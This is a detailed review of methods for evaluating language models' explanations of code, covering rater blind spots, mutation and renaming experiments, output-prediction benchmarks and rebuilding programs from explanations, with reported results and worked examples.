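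The same thing can happen to a model judge. In the example with 10 wrong explanations out of 100, suppose one judge finds all ten and another finds only the six that people found. The first judge disagrees with people about four explanations and gets a kappa of 0.73, while the second always agrees with them and gets a kappa of 1. A researcher who picks the judge with the higher kappa will pick the one that misses the same four errors people missed.

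High agreement between models has the same weakness. Two models trained on similar data may misread code in the same way, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the explaining model will approve the explanation. Fang and colleagues ran this risk when they used GPT-4 to compare its own explanations. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using close agreement between models as a sign that models suit a rating task, but in their own results for conciseness, models agreed with each other at 0.74 and with people at only 0.21.

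### Ways to find the missed errors

Raters can test an explanation by choosing an input, using the explanation to predict what the program will do, and then running the code. For the function g, the input [-3, -1] is enough to show that "returns the largest number in the list" is wrong. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run code but still accepted many wrong programs, largely because they tried only a few simple inputs. A study should therefore give raters a list of inputs to try, such as an empty list, a list with one number, and negative or very large numbers.

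Raters can also check an explanation claim by claim. Maharaj and colleagues had eight Java experts review 411 summaries by seven models, judging whether each summary correctly described every variable, method or other part of the code it mentioned. About 3% of the descriptions were wrong, but a summary mentioned 24 parts on average, and 32% of the summaries contained at least one wrong description. A rater who forms a single overall impression can easily miss one wrong detail out of 24.

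Judgements about single claims were also fairly consistent. Two groups of experts independently checked nearly half of the descriptions and agreed with a kappa of 0.72. The method's main weakness is that it finds false statements but not omissions, so it needs a separate question about completeness. A model can do some of the checking. Maharaj and colleagues built a system that lists the parts of the code a summary mentions and uses a model to verify each description. Its F1 score was 73%, a measure that is high only when a system catches most errors and raises few false alarms.

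The main obstacle is time. The table shows the cost of having one rater for each item, based on the time raters took in three studies and the 60 dollars an hour that Haque and colleagues paid.

| What the rater does | Time per item | Cost for 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and scores the summary (Haque and colleagues) | About 1 minute | $300 |
| Tests a program (Wen and colleagues) | About 9 minutes | $2,700 |
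| Checks every description in a summary (Maharaj and colleagues) | 30 minutes or more | $9,000 or more |

Maharaj and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the summaries they had planned to study once they saw how long the checking took. A cheaper plan is to have raters score every explanation quickly, then check a random sample of the accepted ones claim by claim. Checking 60 would cost about $1,800. If all 60 were correct, we could reasonably conclude that fewer than 5% of the accepted explanations are wrong.

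Researchers can also measure what share of errors raters catch by planting some. They take explanations they know are correct, make a detail false in some of them, and mix these in with the rest. If raters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find six errors that the researchers didn't plant, the true number of unplanted errors is probably about 6/0.6, or ten.

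With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the true number of errors could be from 7 to 17. If raters caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 9 and 12.

Raters also reject some correct explanations, and the study should allow for that. The correct explanations in the mix show how often it happens, and the estimate becomes:

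error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose raters reject 9 of 100 explanations. If they catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 3.3% of correct explanations, the estimated error rate is (0.09 − 0.033)/(0.60 − 0.033), or about 10%. The uncorrected rate, 9%, is close only because the wrong rejections happen to make up for most of the missed errors.

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants errors in explanations of code and counts how many human readers find them, though material for one already exists. *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2025) describes how researchers added logical errors to code, based on common student misunderstandings, and changed the explanations to match, which made them wrong for the original code. The researchers also removed details from other explanations to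 make 1,296 incomplete ones. They tested whether models, but not people, could find the faults.

Planted errors also need to be about as hard to spot as the ones that models make. If they are easier to spot, the catch rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low. Researchers could avoid this by planting real model mistakes, such as the database lookup in the explanation of getJobID. Maharaj and colleagues found 130 summaries with such mistakes, which researchers could mix into an ordinary rating study to see how many the raters accept.

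## What happens to the explanation when the code is changed

Researchers can change the code and ask the model to explain it again, rather than relying on raters to notice errors. The explanation should change when an edit changes what the program does. An edit that changes only the names should leave the description of the program's behaviour the same, because the program runs as before.

The function g, which returns the largest number in a list or 0 if none is positive, can illustrate both experiments. Replacing ">" with "<" makes g return the smallest number, or 0 if none is negative. If a model still writes that g "finds and returns the largest number", it has missed the edit. Software engineers call a small deliberate edit like this a mutation, and normally use it to check whether a program's tests would catch a fault. The opposite experiment keeps the ">" but renames g to countItems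 and m to total. If the model now writes that the function counts the items in a list, it must have relied on the names.

Both experiments test the premise that explanations could not have come from names and familiar patterns alone, which ordinary ratings can't do.

### Edits that change behaviour

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) edited programs by hand in three ways. A statement edit removes, repeats or moves a line. A value edit changes a constant or a parameter, for example from 1 to 2. A decision edit changes an arithmetic or logical operator, for example from "equals" to "does not equal". GPT-4 explained the original and the edited program in separate sessions, with the same short prompt and a temperature of 0, the least random setting.

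A person then compared the two explanations and counted the edit as reflected if it was identifiable from them. This is easier than ordinary rating because the judge knows what changed and only has to look for one detail. Two of the authors independently judged the 324 edits in the first experiment and agreed on 96.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. Overall, GPT-4's explanations reflected about 39% of the edits.

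One of the edited functions was this one, in Python:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

A min-heap is a list arranged so that the smallest element comes first. The original function returned the first element, self.heap[0], and the edited one returned the last, which usually isn't the smallest. GPT-4 explained both versions with the same sentence: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap."

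A rater who saw only the original code would rightly have given that sentence full marks for accuracy. GPT-4 may have relied on the name get_min, or on having seen many heaps in which such a function returns the first element. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the researchers kept the original names and the edit made get_min a false description of the function. Making the same edit in a version with neutral names would help to separate the two possibilities.

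For this experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to create 12 programs, three of each of four types, and then made 27 edits to each one. In the table below, a class is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it, and a multithreaded program carries out several sequences of instructions at the same time.

| Type of program | Edits that GPT-4's explanations reflected |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
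| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

Neither the kind of edit nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference overall to whether the explanation reflected the edit. Program length did matter, with a median of 60 lines when the explanation reflected the edit and 116 when it didn't.

Each percentage in the table comes from only three programs. The researchers' significance test treats all 324 edits as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The gap between single functions and the other three types is so large that it is probably real, but the order of those three could easily depend on which programs the researchers used.

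### False explanations and vague ones

Some of GPT-4's explanations were false because they still described the original program. The researchers edited merge sort, a standard sorting method, by deleting a line that moves to the next position in a list. GPT-4's explanation still included this step. Another program measured how full a table was by dividing the number of items by the number of slots. The researchers changed the division to multiplication, but GPT-4 still described division. A third program printed customers' wallet balances after the label "Wallet: ". The researchers changed it to print the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label, and GPT-4 wrote that it printed wallet balances.

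Other explanations were too general to show the edit. One function searched for the root of a set and returned it. The researchers removed the return value, which would make the rest of the program fail. GPT-4 described the search both before and after the edit, but never mentioned what the function returned.

Khatib and colleagues count both false and vague explanations as failures, and they don't report how many there were of each. A false explanation is evidence that the model misread the code, whereas a vague one may only mean that the prompt didn't ask for detail. GPT-4's 17.3% on multithreaded programs therefore doesn't mean it was wrong about the other 82.7% of edits. Vagueness probably accounts for more of the failures on long programs, because an explanation of a long program has less room for each line. A better design would record separately whether an explanation reflects the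 edit, contradicts it or leaves it out. Researchers could also ask the model directly about the function they edited.

The test is also too easy, because a line-by-line explanation changes whenever a line changes, even if its author has no idea what the program achieves. Merge sort splits a list in two, sorts each part and merges them. In one edit, the researchers made it split only lists of more than two items, instead of more than one. GPT-4's explanation passed because it correctly stated the new condition. But a model could state that condition without noticing that the program no longer sorts lists of two items.

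GPT-4 went further with an edit that split the list a third of the way along instead of halfway. It called this a mistake and gave the correct calculation. In a standard merge sort, however, the edit would crash the program, not just make the split uneven. A third of two rounds down to zero, so a two-item list is split into an empty list and the same two items. The function keeps calling itself on those two items until Python stops it with an error. GPT-4 doesn't mention this in the passage that Khatib and colleagues quote. The passage shows that it noticed a departure from the usual algorithm, which is easier than working out what the altered program does.

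### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The code might have been easier for GPT-4 to explain because GPT-4 had helped write it. So the researchers also took 50 random programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people wrote from scratch or from non-public sources so that models wouldn't already know the answers. They made one edit of each kind to every program and tested both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 on the resulting 150 edits.

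| Kind of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Most of these programs are single functions, but GPT-4 did much worse on them than on the single functions in the first experiment. It may have done better on the earlier programs because it helped write them, or the new ones may be harder.

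One author judged all 150 pairs of explanations for each model. Khatib and colleagues argue that any bias would affect both models equally, but that isn't guaranteed, because a model that writes longer explanations gives the judge more chances to find the edit. Still, only a very strong bias would produce a gap of 36 points. Correctness ratings can't differ by that much when they are already near the maximum.

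GPT-5.2 missed 22 edits, 12 of them statement edits. In more than 48% of the cases where its explanation reflected the edit, it also said something was wrong, using words such as "bug" or "will crash". Programmers would find such warnings useful. But most of these programs use well-known algorithms, so a model can often spot an edit by comparing the code with the standard version, which doesn't exist for much business software.

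The researchers tested GPT-5.2 only on these simpler programs, not on the classes and multithreaded code where GPT-4 had done worst. They expect it would do worse on those, though probably not as badly as GPT-4. In a quick trial with one sample from each of the four types of program, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same kinds of failure as GPT-4. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026. These would probably miss fewer edits to single functions, but their performance on larger programs has not been measured.

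### Edits that change only the names

*When Names Disappear* reports the opposite experiment on two collections of Python code. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to contest problems, where names are often a single letter. Four models explained the code with its original names and with uninformative ones. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

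| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The four models score within 1.5 points of each other when classes have their original names, but differ by up to 18 points without them. A study that used only the original code would have found the models about equally good at explaining classes.

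One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. When the code contained names such as MinesweeperGame, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. After the renaming, it described changes to a grid and its neighbouring cells line by line and never mentioned a game. Renaming removed less information from the contest code, where the median variable name was only about two characters long, compared with eight in the classes. The purpose of the contest code is also easier to infer from its algorithms. For example, the explanation of a function that turns a string into a palindrome remained essentially the same after renaming.

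GPT-4o gave all these scores, and no people checked them. Its instructions were to compare each explanation with a reference text, and the top score required an accurate account of the main purpose. An accurate description of the grid that left out Minesweeper would lose points. The drop from 87.3 to 58.7 shows that GPT-4o often failed to state the purpose, not that it got the behaviour wrong. Fang and colleagues' test required only roughly similar functionality, which may be why they found that random names made little difference to GPT-4. GPT-4o was also scoring its own explanations, but favouritism can't easily explain the drop, because the scores for those explanations fell furthest.

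Output prediction, in which a model states what a program returns without running it, is a better test of behaviour because the program's purpose doesn't matter. On difficult contest programs, replacing the names with strings of look-alike characters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 68.7%, while misleading names lowered it only to 82.3%. The other three models also lost more accuracy with look-alike names than with misleading ones. Much of the loss on contest code may therefore come from mixing up the variables rather than missing their meaning. The pattern was less consistent on classes.

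The researchers also looked for signs of memorization by giving the models new inputs and counting how often they answered with the output for the old input. On contest code, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with the look-alike names and twice with the misleading ones. The original names apparently helped it recall answers it had seen before.

### Missing names and misleading names

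A model that does worse without names may only be missing useful information. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong names mislead it. They replaced the names in 600 functions either with neutral placeholders, such as func0 and var1, or with names from an unrelated function. The model then chose between two descriptions, one of the code shown and one of the function that had supplied the names.

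| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did essentially as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could match the code to its description without help from the names. With misleading names, they chose the wrong description between 21% and 27% of the time, although the code still contained all the information they had needed when the names were neutral. This is good evidence that the models relied too much on the names.

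The same thing happened to a lesser degree when models wrote their own explanations. Their wording moved towards the description of the function that had supplied the names, but stayed closer to the correct one. This result is weaker because Shen and colleagues measured it by word overlap. When they scrambled the order of everything in the code, GPT-3.5's overlap score fell only from 18.75 to 15.04, about the same as its score for orderly code with neutral names, so word overlap is a weak measure of accuracy.

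Showing the models examples of renamed code, or telling them to replace suspicious names before summarizing, reduced the effect of misleading names on summaries but didn't remove it. The effect was small when the surrounding code made the answer plain. In a separate test, models had to state what type of data, such as a number or a list, each of 317 variables held. The researchers had chosen variables whose type was clear without the name. Changing the names changed accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and sometimes raised it.

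All of these models are old. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a more recent one, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*. The model corrected wrong names in readable code but kept them when it reconstructed obfuscated code, even when told to check each name. Yet in 15 of 17 runs, it also wrote comments that correctly described what the misnamed parts did. Asking it to write a program from scratch instead of restoring the old one removed most of the wrong names.

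The study covers only two programs, and the 15 of 17 result comes from a single scorer who knew which names were wrong. If the finding holds more widely, a wrong name in a model's output doesn't prove that the model misread the code. The model may have treated the names as part of the text it had to restore. Anyone scoring such output should look at how it describes the code's behaviour.

### People rely on names too

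Programmers choose names to help readers, so it may seem unfair to criticize models for using them. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found an error in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. Descriptive names didn't help them find syntax errors faster, a task that doesn't require understanding what the code does.

Wrong names mislead people as well. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters. Developers understood three of the methods faster with the original names, but there was no significant difference for the other three, because their original names were poor or even misleading. In a thesis on this work, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones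 and can cause developers to misunderstand the code. The models that Shen and colleagues tested showed the same pattern.

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions with only pencil and paper. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same 20 functions to seven small models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the students and from the two most accurate models.

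| Version of the code | All students | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.5 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Uninformative names | 38.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Order of steps disguised | 34.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Uninformative names and order disguised | 31.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

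Renaming lowered the students' accuracy by only about two points, but they needed roughly a minute longer per question, on top of an average of 140 seconds. The experiment probably understates how much people use names. Even the "original" versions had a neutral function name, myFunct, and Shen and colleagues found that replacing function names harmed models' explanations more than replacing other names. The students gave only about 120 answers for each version, so a difference of less than about 12 points could easily be chance.

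Misleading names lowered both models' scores by more than ten points, while uninformative names made almost no difference. The most experienced students did best with misleading names. Le and colleagues think these students relied on the structure of the code instead of the names. No model showed the same improvement. But this group of students seems to have given only about 30 answers per version, so the rise from 40.5% to 55.6% may well be luck. The students were also still undergraduates, and the models, with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), are far smaller than the ones programmers normally use to explain code.

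Such results don't show that models read code in a fundamentally different way from people, and Shen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. But a false explanation is still false if people make the same mistake. A programmer who misdescribes a function because they trusted its misleading name has also failed to understand it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns purpose. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem* contrasts the statement that a program "reserves an airline seat" with a restatement of the code's own conditions and function calls. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993), in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, argue that connecting code to such human ideas takes informed guesses as well as strict deduction. Names are often the best evidence for those guesses.

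Suppose a function calculates a * (1 + b / 100). If the variables are called price and taxRate, it adds sales tax. If they are called balance and interestRate, it adds a year's interest. If they are called a and b, a reader can't tell which it does, but can still see that it increases a by b percent. A model that stops mentioning sales tax after the variables are renamed a and b has made no mistake unless it gets the percentage wrong.

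A fair renaming test should score descriptions of the code's behaviour and purpose separately, since only the description of behaviour should be expected to stay accurate after renaming. *When Names Disappear* scores the two together, so its results can't show how much of the drop in explanation scores was unavoidable. Minesweeper is a borderline case, because a reader who knows the rules might recognise the game from the code alone.

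When code calls a function named deleteUser that is defined in another file, the name is the only evidence of what the call does. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by renaming only things defined in the code the model could see.

### Using both kinds of edit to check one explanation

Researchers can also combine the two experiments to find wrong explanations without a human rater. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* for models that fix bugs and explain their fixes. Their system, MetaReJ, makes several versions of the faulty program. Some look different but contain the same bug, and others behave differently. MetaReJ runs the program's tests to confirm that versions with the same bug fail the same tests as the original and that the others fail different ones.

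The model then explains how to fix each version, with its original fix as a reference. Finally, MetaReJ prompts the model to judge whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. The model should answer yes for the versions with the same bug and no for the others. If its answers break this rule often enough, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong.

In one example, a function could fail because it returned a piece of text without checking that the text existed. One repair system blamed the wrong part of the code, and its fix passed every available test but was incorrect. When questioned, it rejected its own explanation of an equivalent version of the code and accepted one that belonged to a different bug. Another system, which had identified the missing check, answered both questions correctly.

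Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested the method on 1,756 explanations that they had labelled by hand. On average, 92% of the explanations it flagged were wrong, and it caught 64% of the wrong ones. The correlation between its results and the labels was only 0.39. These figures suggest that about 75% of the explanations were wrong, so flagging every explanation would have been right that often. The method also depends on the model contradicting itself, so it misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

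## Tests a computer can mark: predicting outputs and rebuilding the program

A person still has to judge whether two explanations of edited code differ in the right way. A computer can mark a task if it can check the answer, such as the returned value in output prediction. When a model rebuilds a program from an explanation alone, the computer can mark the new program by running tests on it.

The function below comes, with shorter names, from *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for most recent work on output prediction.

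```python
def h(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        a.append(a[i])
    return a
```

In Python, a[-1] is the last item in a list, a[-2] is the one before it, and so on. For the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], n is 5, so i runs from -4 to -1. At each step the function copies one item to the end of the list.

| i | List before the step | Item copied to the end |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
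| -3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| -2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| -1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which a computer can immediately mark wrong by comparing the two lists. GPT-4's answer would be right if the list didn't grow while the loop was running. The same misreading could produce a fluent explanation, such as "adds a copy of every item except the first", which a rater who didn't trace the loop would probably accept.

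CRUXEval has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input, and the model being tested must predict the output. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama, an open model from Meta, write about 102,000 functions that use common operations on text, lists and dictionaries, and ran them to get the correct outputs. They removed functions with difficult arithmetic, long running times or random results, then drew 800 at random from the rest. They think a good programmer could answer each question in about a minute without taking notes. In a second task, the model sees the output instead and can answer with any input that produces it.

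GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it had to answer at once, and 81% when it could write out its reasoning first. The best open models got 44% right without reasoning. Because a computer does the marking, the benchmark can use far more programs than a typical rating study, and the standard error from the choice of functions is only about 1.5 percentage points.

The results also suggest that skills don't always go together in models as they do in students. WizardCoder is a version of Code Llama trained further on data from GPT models. The training raised its success at writing short programs from 53.7% to 73.2%, but it was no better than Code Llama at predicting outputs. The reverse can happen too. *CWM* (2025) describes a Meta model whose training included records of Python programs running step by step. In an experiment cited by *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State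 Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), such records raised a smaller version's CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its success at fixing real software stayed at about 18%. But among models without such training, writing and prediction scores tended to rise together.

### Scores in 2026

CRUXEval scores still differ among small and old models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested models with about seven billion parameters on 200 of the functions and reports scores of 17.5% for Llama 2, 36.5% for Code Llama and 45.5% for DeepSeek-Coder. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that the larger CWM scores 85.0% on the benchmark. To test stronger models, researchers have made the questions harder.

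*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Models had no tools, so they couldn't run the code. Each case has four questions. For two of them, the model must predict what the program prints, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a long one. For the other two, it must give the values of certain variables at a point in the long run, either during a loop or just after it.

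In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones. The answer is 9 for the short input, which has 5 characters, and 251,502 for the long input, which has 1,002. The questions about variables ask for three values after 501 passes through the loop and again when the loop has finished.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong. The first four rows are for models with reasoning set to high.

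| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

The top two models are 1.5 points apart on short runs, which could easily be chance with 400 questions, but almost 24 points apart on variables after the loop. CRUXEval probably can't separate the strongest models any more, because its functions are shorter than most of these programs, but the harder questions still can. Stronger models released since then may have closed some of the gaps.

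Questions about the same program were harder when the input was longer. The four models with high reasoning answered 1,372 pairs of questions about Python programs. They got only the short run right in 339 pairs and only the long run right in 26. Length may not be the only reason, because a longer input can also lead to larger numbers, a longer answer and different branches of the code.

The models did worst on 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the others answered none. One routine can't represent library code in general, but this result is a reason not to assume that scores on contest solutions carry over to it.

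### Right outputs and wrong intermediate values

A model can predict a program's output correctly and still give wrong values for the variables that lead to it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoRE* with 60 programming problems and 255 programs that solve them, about four for each. They also wrote 243 questions about what happens partway through a run. A typical question is about a function that adds up the numbers in each row of a table and stops reading a row when it reaches -1. If the total is 6 before the row [10, -1, 5], what is it when the function stops reading that row? The answer is 16.

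When predicting outputs, a model succeeded on a problem only if it was right for every program and every test input. The table compares this score with the percentage of intermediate questions the model answered correctly. "Direct" means the model was just asked for the answer, and "steps" means it was asked to reason step by step.

| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate values, direct | Outputs, steps | Intermediate values, steps |
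|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's direct answers "superficial execution" and take it as evidence that the model relies on shortcuts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the intermediate questions were separate from the output questions, so the experiment doesn't show which values GPT-5 used when it got an output right. GPT-5 could also work out most of the values it had missed, since its score more than tripled when it was asked to reason in steps.

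With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models in the study also got suspiciously similar scores, between 63% and 68%, although they differed widely at predicting outputs. Some of the questions, which language models wrote and human experts checked, may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

A correct output doesn't prove that a model followed every step. It may have recognised the algorithm or found a formula that gives the answer directly. Finding a formula can show insight, as when someone finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. Recognising the algorithm is riskier, because the answer may be wrong if the code differs from the usual version.

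### Purpose, edge cases and complexity

*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* compares prediction and explanation on the same functions. It tests two older models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and a seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, on 300 Python functions from five collections. Each model predicted one output per function. For 60 of the functions, it also answered a written question about the function's purpose, the role of a variable or an edge case, and people marked these answers.

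One function works out how many candies to give a row of children according to their ratings. In the prediction task, the model has to give the function's output for the ratings [1, 0, 2], which is 5. A written question might require the model to explain what the variable "candies" does. To answer correctly, the model has to say that the variable holds each child's share and that the function updates it in two passes, one in each direction.

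The researchers sorted the functions into bands using two measures that software engineers apply to human-written code. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decision points, such as loops and conditions, plus one. Nesting depth is how many of these sit inside one another. The function g has a condition inside a loop, so its complexity is 3 and its depth is 2. These values fall in different bands, and the researchers used the higher band in such cases, so g is in the medium band.

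| Complexity | DeepSeek, outputs | DeepSeek, written questions | Code Llama, outputs | Code Llama, written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.5% | 100% | 87.0% | 90% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 90% | 69.2% | 80% |
| High | 52.8% | 75% | 47.2% | 60% |

On complex functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered three quarters of the written questions but predicted only about half of the outputs. Someone who saw only the written answers would overestimate how well it followed the code. But the prompts widened this gap, because the model had to give outputs without any reasoning, while it could use one or two sentences for the written questions. Being able to reason first raised GPT-4's score on CRUXEval by 18 points.

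DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 95% of the questions about purpose right, 90% of those about variables and 80% of those about edge cases. Code Llama's scores were 85%, 80% and 65%. One would expect this order if models often recognise what a function is for without working through it. But each of the 60 functions had only one question, so the scores for purpose and edge cases come from different functions, 20 for each. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's gap between them is only three answers, which could easily be luck. Code Llama's similar result adds little evidence, because it answered the same questions.

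The overall level of the scores is also puzzling, because Code Llama got 76% on the study's 46 functions from CRUXEval, while a Code Llama of about the same size got 36.5% in *From Brewing to Resolution*. The 46 functions may have been unusually easy. The comparison between bands is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

In that comparison, every high-complexity function also comes from two harder collections, and every low-complexity one from three easier ones. Medium-complexity functions come from all five, so the published totals allow a rough check of whether the collection matters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted the outputs of 17 of the 22 medium functions from the harder collections (77%) and 79 of the 98 from the easier ones (81%), so the collection made little difference for that model. Code Llama scored 50% and 73%, so its decline on more complex functions may be due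 as much to the kind of problem as to the number of loops and conditions.

Other research suggests that measures designed for human readers predict a model's mistakes poorly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) showed models a Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. They then tried to predict which questions each of five models would get wrong. They measured these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted score than one it got wrong, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

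The predictions could draw on about 300 measures, including length, loops and cyclomatic complexity, but the best averaged only 0.63. Length was the measure that helped most often. A small language model that read the code, input and proposed output reached 0.86. Part of its advantage may come from seeing the proposed output, since the measures record little about it beyond its length. Still, the result shows that the mistakes follow patterns that the standard measures miss.

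The October 2026 benchmark supports the same conclusion. Its researchers looked for higher cyclomatic complexity among failed predictions in 94 separate comparisons and found it in 12, when they could expect about five by chance. This makes sense because complexity describes the code, not a particular run. A tangled program may take a short path for one input, and a simple loop may run a thousand times. The function h has only one loop and would count as low complexity, yet GPT-4 got it wrong. Researchers who want difficult programs for a rating study should therefore try them on a model first.

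### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

Output prediction tests the model but not its explanation, which might still be vague or wrong. Rebuilding tests the explanation itself. HumanEvalExplain, which Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Language Models for Code Summarization*, works in three steps:

1. A model reads a correct function and explains it.
2. The same model gets only its explanation and writes the function again.
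3. A computer runs the new function on a set of tests.

The functions come from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming problems with about eight tests each. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the benchmark's score is the average over all problems. If 4 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.4 but pass@5 is 0.98. A high pass@5 may only mean that one of the five attempts guessed correctly where the explanation was unclear, so pass@1 is the better measure of an explanation.

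The score depends on how well the model both explains and writes code. The table compares models' pass@1 scores on the Python portion of HumanEvalExplain with their scores when they wrote the functions from the original human descriptions.

| Model | From the human description | From the model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OctoCoder | 46.2% | 35.1% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-13B | 42.7% | 40.2% |
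| WaveCoder-CL-13B | 55.4% | 45.7% |
| WaveCoder-DS-6.7B | 64.0% | 48.2% |

WaveCoder-DS has the highest score for explanations, but it also loses the most compared with what it can do from a human description. CodeLlama-Instruct loses almost nothing, which suggests that it explains code better than WaveCoder-DS despite its lower benchmark score. The comparison is rough because different groups ran some of the tests, and all four models are from 2023. A study of current models would be much easier to interpret if it reported both columns rather than only the second.

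A failed rebuild may therefore result from the writing step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, had models describe how to solve 200 contest problems and then write the programs. The models described problems rather than existing code, but the same difficulty arises. A model judge scored the descriptions up to 20 percentage points higher than the programs, so a good description often didn't lead to a working program. Models that received correct human descriptions did much better, but still failed many of the hardest problems.

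The function g returns the largest number in a list, or 0 if none is positive. The three explanations of g show what rebuilding can and can't detect.

| Explanation | Program a model would probably write | Test with [3, 8, 5] | Test with [-3, -1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Returns the largest number, or 0 if none is positive | Pass | Pass |
| Smooth | Returns the largest number | Pass | Fail (returns -1, not 0) |
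| Line by line | A copy of g | Pass | Pass |

If the tests include a list with no positive numbers, the smooth explanation fails, and no human has to notice its mistake. If they don't, all three explanations pass. Weak tests are a problem for HumanEval. According to Szalontai and colleagues, many models' scores turned out to have been too high when a later version used 80 times as many tests.

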